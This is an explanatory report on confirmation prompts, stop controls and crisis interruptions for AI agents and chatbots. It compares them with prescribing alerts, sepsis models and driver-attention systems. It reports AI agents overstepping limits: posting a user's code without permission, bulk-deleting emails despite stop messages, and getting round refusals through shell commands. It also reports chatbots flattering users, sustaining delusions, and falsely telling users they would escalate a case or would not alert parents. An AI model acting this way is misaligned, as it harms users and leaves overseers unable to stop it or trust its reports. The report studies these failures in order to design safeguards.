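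Researchers collected 44 real cases in which agents exceeded their instructions and turned them into 286 tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult a forum, but does not authorise it to post from the user's account. One agent published sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the correct fix. A test that checked only whether the agent solved the problem would have counted this as a success.

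Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination (with GPT-5.6 Sol) to 26.6% for the worst (with GLM 5.3). Higher reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. In matched tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%), so a filter for prompt injections would not solve the problem.

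The 19.2% rate of overstepping is best understood as how often a model's own judgement failed under difficult conditions with no other safeguards. The researchers based the tasks on known failures, built in pressures to overstep, and deliberately left out access controls that would have blocked the unauthorised action. Their statement that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one is therefore too pessimistic for everyday use.

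Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often (45.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often (8.3%). Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user and 21.6% of the others. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, program, reasoning effort and type of task. But the agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked more often when the limits of a task were obvious. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal, which a tired human might not do.

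Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found in *Overeager Coding Agents* that Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it had permission to do, but overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios without that statement. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the same experiment found much less overstepping in OpenHands, an agent program that asks before continuing, than in more permissive programs. Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenHands but found little difference between it and other programs. The results may conflict because Zhang and colleagues chose to leave out access controls.

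### Enforcing the rule outside the model

A model that reliably asks for confirmation in tests can still lose the instruction to ask. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to review her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to". In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to fill the agent's context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. The software then compressed the earlier conversation, and Yue's instruction was lost.

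The agent then started deleting emails in bulk. Over about three minutes, Yue sent it messages from her phone, including "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. She had to run to the Mac mini where the agent was operating. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she stopped it by killing all the processes on the computer.

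A model that followed instructions more reliably would not have solved this problem, because the instruction was no longer in its context. The case was not unique. In 56 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, an agent failed to follow an explicit instruction. The agent ignored the instruction in 38 of these reports, and the software dropped it from the context in 28; some reports involved both.

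The approval rule should therefore be part of the program that carries out the agent's actions. In Yue's case, the program could have let the agent read emails but held every deletion until she pressed a button on an approval screen. The agent might still have lost her instruction and tried to clear the inbox, but this would only have produced a queue of unwanted requests. The agent must also have no access to the button, so that it cannot approve its own requests or report an approval the user never gave.

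A stop control also needs to work independently of the model. Yue's messages went to the model, so they could work only if the model processed and followed them. A stop button should halt the program directly and work from any device where the user can start a task.

The program must also make sure the agent does exactly what the user approved. If the agent changes the recipient or the attachment after the user reads the request, the approval should no longer be valid.

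### After a refusal or no answer

When a user refuses an action, the agent may try to achieve the same result another way. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which shell commands exposed a gap in the rules for built-in file tools. For instance, an agent that could not open a file with its own reading tool could print the contents with the shell command `cat`. A refusal should therefore apply to the effect, such as reading that file, whichever tool the agent uses.

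Letting the user explain a refusal also helps. A developer might reject a cleanup because some of the folders lead to live files. If the agent receives only a "no", it may propose the same deletion with a different command. With the reason, it can leave those folders alone and clear the rest.

If the user doesn't answer a confirmation request, the agent should treat that as a refusal for the time being. Unanswered requests are likely to be common because people want to do other things while an agent works. Eight of the twelve people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study said this. The agent can continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer, and the product can save the request until the user returns. If the situation has changed by then, the product should prepare a new request. For example, a price quote that the agent drafted on Friday may be out of date when the user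 approves it on Monday.

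## Interrupting a conversation that is becoming dangerous

A product can stop a delete command at the one identifiable moment when it is dangerous, but a conversation can become dangerous over days without containing any message that would seem alarming on its own. "You may be onto something" is an ordinary reply to a person with a new idea, but the hundredth such reply to someone who has stopped sleeping may help to sustain a delusion.

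The trigger therefore has to depend on the whole conversation. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes a language model evaluator that rereads the full dialogue at every turn and looks for signs of unhealthy attachment. The amount of rereading grows quickly as the conversation gets longer. Over 200 messages, the evaluator would read 20,100 messages in total (1 + 2 + 3 and so on up to 200). If it ran only after every twentieth message, it would read 1,100, but it might detect a sudden crisis up to 19 messages late.

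The person may also be frightened, ashamed or suicidal, so a clumsy interruption can do harm. A needless prompt wastes half a minute of a developer's time, but a teenager who mentions self-harm for the first time may not bring it up again after getting a canned message and a closed chat. The right response depends largely on where the danger comes from. If the chatbot is reinforcing a false belief, part of the solution is less contact with it. If the danger lies elsewhere, the chat may be the only place where the person is talking about it, and it should stay open while the product points them to people who can help.

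Waiting for unmistakable evidence of danger is also risky. In April 2025 Alex Taylor, who had bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, told ChatGPT that he intended to provoke the police into shooting him. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the first replies appeared to encourage his anger, and that safety filters only later triggered messages urging him to seek help. Police shot him dead the same day, after he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

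### Responses from mildest to strongest

The mildest response is for the model to change its own replies, for example by no longer agreeing or by asking whether the person is safe. This doesn't interrupt the flow of the conversation, but it depends entirely on the model. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London tested several chatbots with an invented user who had symptoms of psychosis. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model held back, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safety features can degrade in long chats, where this kind of danger builds up.

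A break reminder interrupts the user regardless of what they have said. OpenAI includes these reminders in ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections it launched in August 2026 for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds.

A crisis message gives a helpline number, such as 988 in the United States. ChatGPT often puts the number in its reply, where the model might omit it. Once triggered, a banner from the surrounding program is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the model to include the number. Approval rules belong outside the model for the same reason.

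The next step is to hand the conversation to a more careful model. Claude Fable 5.2 already switches models for some biology and cybersecurity requests, and a product could do the same when a user shows signs of distress. But a new model that receives the whole transcript might continue in the same way. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recommends gently nudging users to end long sessions and start fresh ones.

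ChatGPT can send an alert by email, text message or push notification to a parent who has linked their account to their child's. eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* reports that when OpenAI introduced these alerts in 2025, it accepted that some would be false alarms but thought it "better to act and alert a parent". A false alarm reveals a private conversation, which can't be undone. The parent may also be the source of the danger, in which case an adult outside the home would be a safer contact.

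Ending the chat is the strongest response. It makes most sense when the chat itself is causing the harm, and even then the last message should tell the person where to go next. Some AI assistants take a milder approach, refusing to continue until the user answers a safety question. ChatGPT's Quiet Hours close the app completely, but they follow a schedule set by a parent, regardless of what the teenager is going through at the time. The screen shown while the app is closed would be a good place for a helpline number.

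### The Allan Brooks case

In May 2025 ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had made a great mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world depended on him. Their conversation exceeded a million words and took 300 hours over about three weeks, or about 14 hours a day. Google's Gemini helped him abandon these beliefs. Gemini encouraged the invented user in the later tests, so Brooks may have benefited from consulting a chatbot that had not spent weeks agreeing with him.

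With Brooks's permission, Adler ran parts of the transcripts through classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released in March 2025 for research on emotional well-being. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming Brooks's uniqueness, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. OpenAI had not committed to using these tools in its product. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

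These percentages are hard to interpret without the same figures for ordinary chats. If ChatGPT was agreeing with nearly everyone at the time, the classifiers would have flagged many harmless conversations too. OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users, so even a detector that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of them each week would interrupt more than a million people. A product could reduce these false alarms by also requiring other signs, such as very long hours of use.

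ChatGPT encouraged Brooks, urging him to build a tractor beam and to contact the US National Security Agency about security flaws. When he finally realised what had happened and said that OpenAI needed to know, ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally". It later told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) explains that ChatGPT could not request a review or see whether any automatic system had flagged the chat. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, and the next was a general message about AI errors.

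A product could have stepped in at several points. Once almost every reply in a long stretch was agreeing with Brooks and praising him, it could have shown a message such as this:

> **This chat may be telling you what you want to hear**
> ChatGPT has agreed with nearly everything you have said here, including claims that nobody has checked. Ask someone who knows the subject before you act on them.
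> [Check the main claim in a new chat] [Continue]

The new chat should start with the claim alone, without the weeks of praise. A stronger response was justified when ChatGPT started urging Brooks to contact government agencies, because his belief could then affect his reputation and other people's time. A check on the model's output could have held back that advice and handed the conversation over.

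The last opportunity needed no detector, because Brooks had asked for help outright. An honest reply would have told him that ChatGPT could not contact OpenAI and given him a working way to reach a person who could. Similarly, Michael Lines alleges in a later lawsuit that ChatGPT kept reinforcing his religious delusions even after he told it he was worried about being delusional, according to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026). A user who voices that doubt provides a clear trigger for interrupting the conversation, and is probably unusually willing to listen at that moment.

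### Tests of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers

Common Sense Media, a US group that reviews technology for families, published its tests of ChatGPT for Teens in October 2026. Its Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts between July and September, about half of them before the product launched, and rated it an "unacceptable risk". ChatGPT generally refused to give instructions for self-harm or take part in sexual roleplay. It failed mostly at bringing in outside help.

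For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers created more than a dozen teen accounts and linked each to a parent account. They posed as four teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all contained explicit disclosures. OpenAI aims to alert parents within an hour, but no alert arrived.

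OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. It called the findings inaccurate because most of the testing might have finished before then, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The Institute checked and found that some accounts had passed the three-hour mark and others had not, but did not publish the numbers. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after seeing a draft of the findings.

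Two older accounts produced four alerts between them. Two alerts came before the launch, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. The two after the launch came within an hour of testing on the relevant topics. The Institute concluded that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations, not on how serious a message is. That may be right, but the older accounts had been in use for weeks, so the linking delay could explain much of the pattern. The best evidence for the Institute's view is the new accounts that had passed three hours, but nobody outside the Institute knows how many there were.

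Under either explanation, a parent who sets up alerts during a bad week and hears nothing will probably assume that nothing has happened. The settings screen could at least show when alerts will become active. The alerts that did arrive left out the time of the conversation, and no more came when testers kept raising the same topics. In one test, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old persona that it would not contact their parents, although parental notifications were on. As in the Brooks case, the model gave a distressed person false information about the safety system around it.

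The Institute also tested how often ChatGPT offered help in the chat itself. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the Institute's 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how often the replies to those prompts named a hotline.

| Topic | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
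| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| All 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |

If referrals to doctors and other professionals also count, 74% of replies after the launch offered some resource, compared with 77% before. The Institute based its headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, on the 74% figure. But 94% of replies after the launch encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult, so at least about three-quarters of the cases counted as missed must have included that advice. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings did not necessarily cause the drop in hotline numbers.

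*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that its own, larger data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the period. Both findings could be true. The number of displays can rise because more teenagers use ChatGPT or because it shows hotlines when nobody needs them. The Institute found that ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in 27 of 30 replies about ADHD, although the Institute's experts thought none of them called for one. Teenagers who often see a helpline number after routine questions may stop noticing it.

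ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions after the launch. Virtually all its earlier replies to the crisis prompts contained at least one, often a check on the teenager's immediate safety, but only 13% of the later ones did. A question such as "Are you safe right now?" is a mild interruption, and the answer would help determine whether a stronger one is needed. Other interruptions were unwelcome. During a conversation about hearing voices, ChatGPT asked a tester to choose between two versions of its reply, and an hour into one about disordered eating, it asked for an App Store rating. The product should stop making such requests once it has flagged a crisis.

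Protections for teenagers also depend on identifying which users are teenagers. Testers posed as middle-school pupils on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never switched the accounts to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried that its age prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some added protections in the meantime. The seven-day test was therefore too short to show that the prediction fails, but a 13-year-old in crisis could go up to two weeks without the full teen protections.

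Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews.

### What companion-chatbot laws require

Several US states now require some of these interruptions in companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing human-like relationship. California Legislature's *CA SB243* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires operators to publish a crisis protocol and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis hotline or similar service. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also show a notice at least every three hours that suggests a break and reminds the user that the chatbot is AI.

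New York's law, in force since November 2025, has a similar crisis requirement. It also requires a notice to users of all ages at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours after that. The notice must state that the user is not communicating with a human, but it does not have to suggest a break (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025).

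Mondaq points out that the New York law does not define when one interaction ends and another begins. This could matter because ChatGPT's break reminders seem to follow the length of a single chat. The Institute's testers saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats with more than 150 messages, and none in three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. A user who followed Adler's advice to start fresh chats would therefore reset the timing of reminders, unless the product counted the person's total time.

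MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) names eleven states with such laws by the middle of 2026 and gives these intervals for the reminder that the chatbot is not human:

| States | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | None required | Every 3 hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every 3 hours | Every hour |

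All of these laws require crisis referrals. Connecticut and Rhode Island also require them for threats against other people, and Georgia and Washington for self-harm related to eating disorders. Some of the laws have not yet taken effect. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* lists a start date of 1 January 2027 for Oregon and Washington.

California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. According to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), the law will limit how long minors can use chatbots and require operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the bill. An earlier version gave operators 12 hours to notify a parent with a linked account, compared with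 OpenAI's own target of one hour.

*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the new law requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections for minors. SB 243's break reminders, by contrast, apply only to users the operator knows are minors, so a company could avoid the duty by not finding out its users' ages.

### The argument over timed reminders

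A timed reminder appears on schedule regardless of what is happening in the conversation. A teenager who discloses a suicide plan in the fifth minute gets no help from it, and someone who spends an afternoon writing a story with a chatbot sees the same notice as a person in danger. People have the same reasons to ignore it as they have to ignore a static disclaimer.

The message can also address a mistaken belief that the user doesn't hold. Brooks knew he was talking to an AI system, since he asked it to report itself to OpenAI, but he mistakenly believed what it told him. A rule requiring a reminder every three hours would have produced about 100 reminders over his 300 hours of conversation, but "you are not talking to a human" would not have contradicted any part of his delusion.

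Timers avoid some of the failures of detection because they do not depend on recognising sarcasm and users cannot talk them out of a warning. When one of the Institute's testers described symptoms of psychosis and then wrote that it had all been a joke, ChatGPT said it had deleted the disclosures from its memory, whereas a timer would have kept running. Timers also require nobody to analyse private messages, and a regulator can check them with a stopwatch. Long use is at least weak evidence of risk, since safeguards can wear down in long chats and Brooks averaged 14 hours a day.

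Neither the Brooks transcripts nor the Institute's tests can show whether reminders or crisis messages change what people do. The safeguards were missing in Brooks's case, so there is no way to compare what he did with and without them. The Institute's testers were following scripts, so they would not have taken a break or called a helpline. From July 2027, California will require operators to report how many crisis referrals they issued, according to Bass, Berry & Sims. That count won't show how many people sought help, and a company could raise it by showing a hotline number to everyone who asks about ADHD.

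A product can make better use of a timer by having it trigger a closer look. At the three-hour mark, it could run the expensive check on the whole conversation and any other chats from the same day. The person writing a story would then see a short suggestion to take a break, and someone in Brooks's position would see a message about the unverified claim. The product should still respond to signs of immediate danger without waiting for the timer.

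## Alerts for clinicians and drivers

Hospitals and carmakers have used automated alerts for much longer than chatbot companies have, and can check the alerts against patient records and crash data. Doctors and drivers also need a licence, so their responses show how well alerts work on people who have had some preparation.

### Prescribing alerts

Hospital doctors usually order drugs through software that compares each order with the patient's record. If the patient is allergic to the drug, already takes it, or takes something that interacts with it, the software shows an alert before the order goes through. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert. The alert works like an AI agent's confirmation step, except that the doctor proposed the action rather than the software.

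Medication orders often trigger alerts, and doctors override a large share of them. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports 39,286 alerts for 374,133 medication orders over eleven months, or about one for every ten orders. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 systematic review, cites a finding by van der Sijs and colleagues that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

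Researchers in the eleven-month study reviewed the medical records behind 382 alerts, 200 of which doctors had overridden. They judged only 28 of the 382 (7.3%) clinically relevant, so at least 172 of the 200 overrides (86%) dismissed an alert that did not matter for the patient. The sample came from 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often override, so it probably understates how often alerts were relevant overall.

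Doctors did not override the remaining 182 alerts, but at least 154 of those were also irrelevant, so a hospital that counted every alert that wasn't overridden as a success would mostly be counting irrelevant ones.

### Alerts that demand an answer

In prescribing software, a passive alert may be a coloured note beside a drug's name, while an interruptive one covers the screen until the doctor responds. A "hard stop" blocks the order.

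According to the 2025 review, randomised trials support only interruptive alerts. Studies of passive alerts also had positive results, but none was randomised, so something other than the alerts may have changed how the doctors prescribed.

Alerts that require a response can also harm patients. The review describes a near "hard stop" alert that caused clinically important delays to treatment. A patient may get worse while the doctor looks for a way round a false alarm, whereas a developer mistakenly blocked by a coding agent usually loses some time.

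*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, describes some less drastic options. A hospital can divide alerts into tiers, or make doctors give a reason for overriding the most serious ones. It can also use machine learning to suppress alerts based on each doctor's past responses. This last option is risky because a doctor who habitually overrides a correct alert would cause the software to hide it. Single hospitals have shown that they can run all of these systems, but that is weaker evidence than a trial showing that doctors prescribe more safely with them.

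### Removing alerts

The simplest remedy is to show fewer alerts. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) reports a survey in which 76% of doctors found alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by the number and 55% admitted dismissing them unread. The researchers then removed two types of alert, "Powerful Drugs" and "Multiple Prescriptions", which cut the total by about 13,000 a month, and found no significant change in prescriptions.

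This suggests the two types of alert had little effect on what doctors prescribed. If each alert took five seconds to dismiss, removing them saved about 18 hours of doctors' time a month. But the result does not show that doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts, which would be the main safety benefit. There was also no comparison group that kept the old alerts.

There is some indirect evidence that cutting useless alerts makes clinicians heed the rest. The July 2026 review cites a study of UK hospitals in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who got fewer than 10. However, the busiest wards may have had both more alerts and more tired nurses. The case for cutting useless alerts is good, but the evidence for this particular benefit is still weak.

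### A sepsis model in four health systems

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Unlike a prescribing alert, a sepsis alert depends on the patient's condition and can appear when nobody is placing an order, so someone has to leave another task and look at the patient.

The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical records company Epic Systems, gives each emergency or hospital patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the site.

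To compare the sites, the researchers found the alert threshold at each one that let the model catch 60% of sepsis cases (60% sensitivity).

| Health system | Score that triggers an alert | Precision, counting each patient once | Alerts per case within 12 hours | Median warning before sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 35 | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 26 | 10.3 hours |
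| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 22 | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 21 | 4.2 hours |

The precision is low mainly because sepsis is rare. Precision is higher when each patient counts once, but a patient who stays for days gets hundreds of scores, and many may be above the threshold. If every such score raised an alert, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found a similar gap in its own test of the model, with precision of 14.5% by patient but only about 4% by score, or roughly 24 false alarms for every correct alert.

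Wong and colleagues also simulated silencing further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false alarms.

The 60% sensitivity is also a generous estimate. In the first hour of a visit, the model gives no reliable score until a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as misses would lower the model's sensitivity there to about 42%.

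The thresholds differed so much that one hospital cannot safely copy another's. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have had fewer false alarms but caught less than 60% of cases.

The second version is still a clear improvement. At the same sensitivity, the original model's precision was only 7% to 14%. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025. About one in ten of the sepsis patients in the study died in hospital, so a precision of 13% may be acceptable if the first response is a quick check by a nurse. It would be harder to defend if every alert led straight to antibiotics. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

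### The escalation ladder in assisted driving

Partial automation steers a car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. If the system detects that the driver has stopped paying attention, it usually responds in steps:

1. **Visual cue:** An icon or message appears on a display. It disturbs an attentive driver very little, but someone looking at a phone may miss it.
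2. **Sound:** A chime or alarm can reach a driver who is looking elsewhere.
3. **Vibration:** Some cars shake the seat or steering wheel, which can get through loud music.
4. **Slowing:** The car brakes, because the driver may be asleep or ill.
5. **Lockout:** The system turns itself off and stays unavailable, often for the rest of the trip.

The first three steps are runtime warnings. Slowing and lockout reduce the danger even if the driver never responds. Starting gently makes false alarms less annoying, but each step gives an inattentive driver a few more seconds before the next one.

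### How drivers adapt to reminders

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, has studied how drivers adapt to this ladder. Its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports on 14 people who had never used partial automation before and drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot system measured attention only by the turning force on the steering wheel, and its ladder had no vibration step.

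The volunteers drove a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. About half the time, they had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently weren't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. They usually nudged the wheel within about three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout, which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip. One driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts, so they did not deter everyone.

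Between the first week and the fourth, escalations per 1,000 miles fell by 64%, while first reminders rose by 26%. Around each reminder, the drivers increasingly looked away from the road, took both hands off the wheel or did something else. The drop in escalations did not mean that they had become more attentive, because they had learned how long they could ignore the road before they needed to nudge the wheel.

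The experiment showed that people can learn to satisfy an attention check without paying more attention. It was small and had no group without reminders, so it cannot show whether the reminders helped.

Drivers of other cars also become less attentive over time. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes earlier research on Volvo's Pilot Assist, in which signs of disengagement became more than twice as likely once people had used the system for a month. In the 2024 research, 29 people drove a Volvo S90 either before or after its software was updated. The group with updated attention reminders was still distracted more than 30% of the time it used the system. But IIHS had recruited frequent highway drivers for that group, so the figure does not show whether the update helped.

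### Handing back control in seconds

A driver who gets a warning has to look up, work out what is wrong and then brake or steer. At 75 miles an hour, a car would travel about 100 metres in the three seconds that the IIHS volunteers took to nudge the wheel, before any of them had dealt with a hazard.

In February 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at that speed in San Antonio hit a stationary Honda and killed its driver. The Ford was using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but monitors their eyes with a camera. BlueCruise first alerts a driver who has looked away for five seconds, and can add a stronger alert three seconds later. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that the driver got alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. (The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, investigates US crashes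 and makes recommendations.)

Eight seconds should have been enough time to brake, but the alerts were about where the driver was looking and did not warn him of the Honda. In the last five seconds, he looked mostly at the car's central screen and glanced at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance reset the alert timer, though it was too short for him to recognise the hazard.

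The European car-testing programme Euro NCAP has a stricter standard for its top safety ratings. The car must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30, and the count resets only if the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a system built to this standard would probably have detected this before the crash.

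A second BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia a week later, killed two people. The driver was impaired, speeding and probably using a phone. The NTSB found that when someone held a phone at the top of the steering wheel, the camera classified them as looking at the windscreen. The NTSB also said that drivers can switch off automatic emergency braking while using hands-free BlueCruise. This removes a safeguard that works even if the driver is not paying attention, at the time when their attention is most likely to lapse.

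Drivers can also take back control without realising it. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) identified 55 crashes in which moving the wheel appeared to have switched off Autopilot's steering while its cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds later.

### The Tesla Autopilot recall

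NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven incidents in which cars using its steering feature encountered stationary emergency vehicles. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path, and those crashes killed 14 people.

For 109 of these frontal crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver would have had to see the hazard. The estimate was at least five seconds in 59 cases, including 19 in which it was ten or more. Where records showed what the driver did, 82% had not braked or had braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had been meeting Autopilot's test for attention. NHTSA concluded that the warnings had not kept their attention on the road. It studied only crashes, so its figures do not measure how often the warnings worked.

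In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars, nearly all it had sold in the US. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis, but in the recall report it promised a software update with more prominent visual alerts and extra checks when drivers turned on the steering feature or used it away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to the feature.

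Four months later, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update was enough. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the agency knew of 20 crashes involving updated cars. Part of the update was optional, and drivers could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that NHTSA tested cars with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. These findings cast doubt on the update, but without a comparable crash rate from before the recall, the 20 crashes cannot show whether it made driving safer.

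NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, had received the update by the end of 2025. Any remaining problem therefore probably lies in the update's design or in how people use it.

Regulators have since turned to Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that still requires the driver's attention. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating reports that the system had broken traffic laws. In a separate investigation covering 3.2 million cars, which it escalated in March 2026, the agency is examining whether the system fails to detect problems or warn drivers when visibility is poor. Such a failure would be especially dangerous for drivers who assume that no warning means no problem.

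In September 2026, US Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government to act on videos of drivers who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas. *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NBC News had found 43 such videos, 17 of them from 2026. The videos do not show how common sleeping at the wheel is, but they suggest that some drivers can still get past the safeguards. Krishnamoorthi also asked whether NHTSA had tested the cars with drivers using hats or sunglasses to interfere with the camera.

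US law still sets no performance standard for systems that monitor drivers. The EU has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026.

### What carries over to AI assistants

The IIHS findings apply most directly to approval prompts. A click on a prompt, like a nudge of the wheel, shows that someone was present but not that they were paying attention. An agent could look at the pattern over time, as Euro NCAP's standard does. For example, after ten approvals that each took less than a second, it could pause and show what the user has just allowed, and one slower click should not reset the count.

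Products should also make it easy to intervene. Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to steer and then switched its steering off, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from intervening. Other systems let the driver steer and then resumed. A coding agent should likewise let a developer correct one file without cancelling the whole job. If the developer takes over, the screen should show which processes are still running, so that nobody repeats the mistake of the drivers who had switched off only the steering.

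Agents have a large advantage over cars because they can usually wait for an answer. A car cannot stop safely in the middle of a motorway while its driver works out what is happening.

The medical evidence is harder to apply to AI products. Clinicians have training and a professional duty to their patients, and hospital systems record what they order and which alerts they override. A pharmacist or nurse may also catch a mistake before the patient gets the drug. People using a chatbot alone at home usually have none of these protections, so a rate of ignored warnings that is tolerable in a hospital could be dangerous for them.

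Hospitals can also check whether their alerts were right, because they know which patients later developed sepsis. A chatbot company rarely learns whether someone who dismissed a warning about fasting became ill. It can copy the experiment of removing alerts and seeing whether behaviour changes, but it will struggle to measure how many of its warnings were correct.

Clinicians and drivers can usually check an alert themselves, by examining the patient or looking at the road. Someone whose chatbot warns that a drug dose may be wrong often has only the chatbot to ask, so the warning should show the dose from the official leaflet and suggest calling a pharmacist.

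## Why people stop heeding warnings, and what slows it

People may click past a warning for at least four reasons: habituation, distrust, fatigue, and a judgement that reading it is not worth the time. The click looks the same whatever the reason, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

### Four causes of the same click

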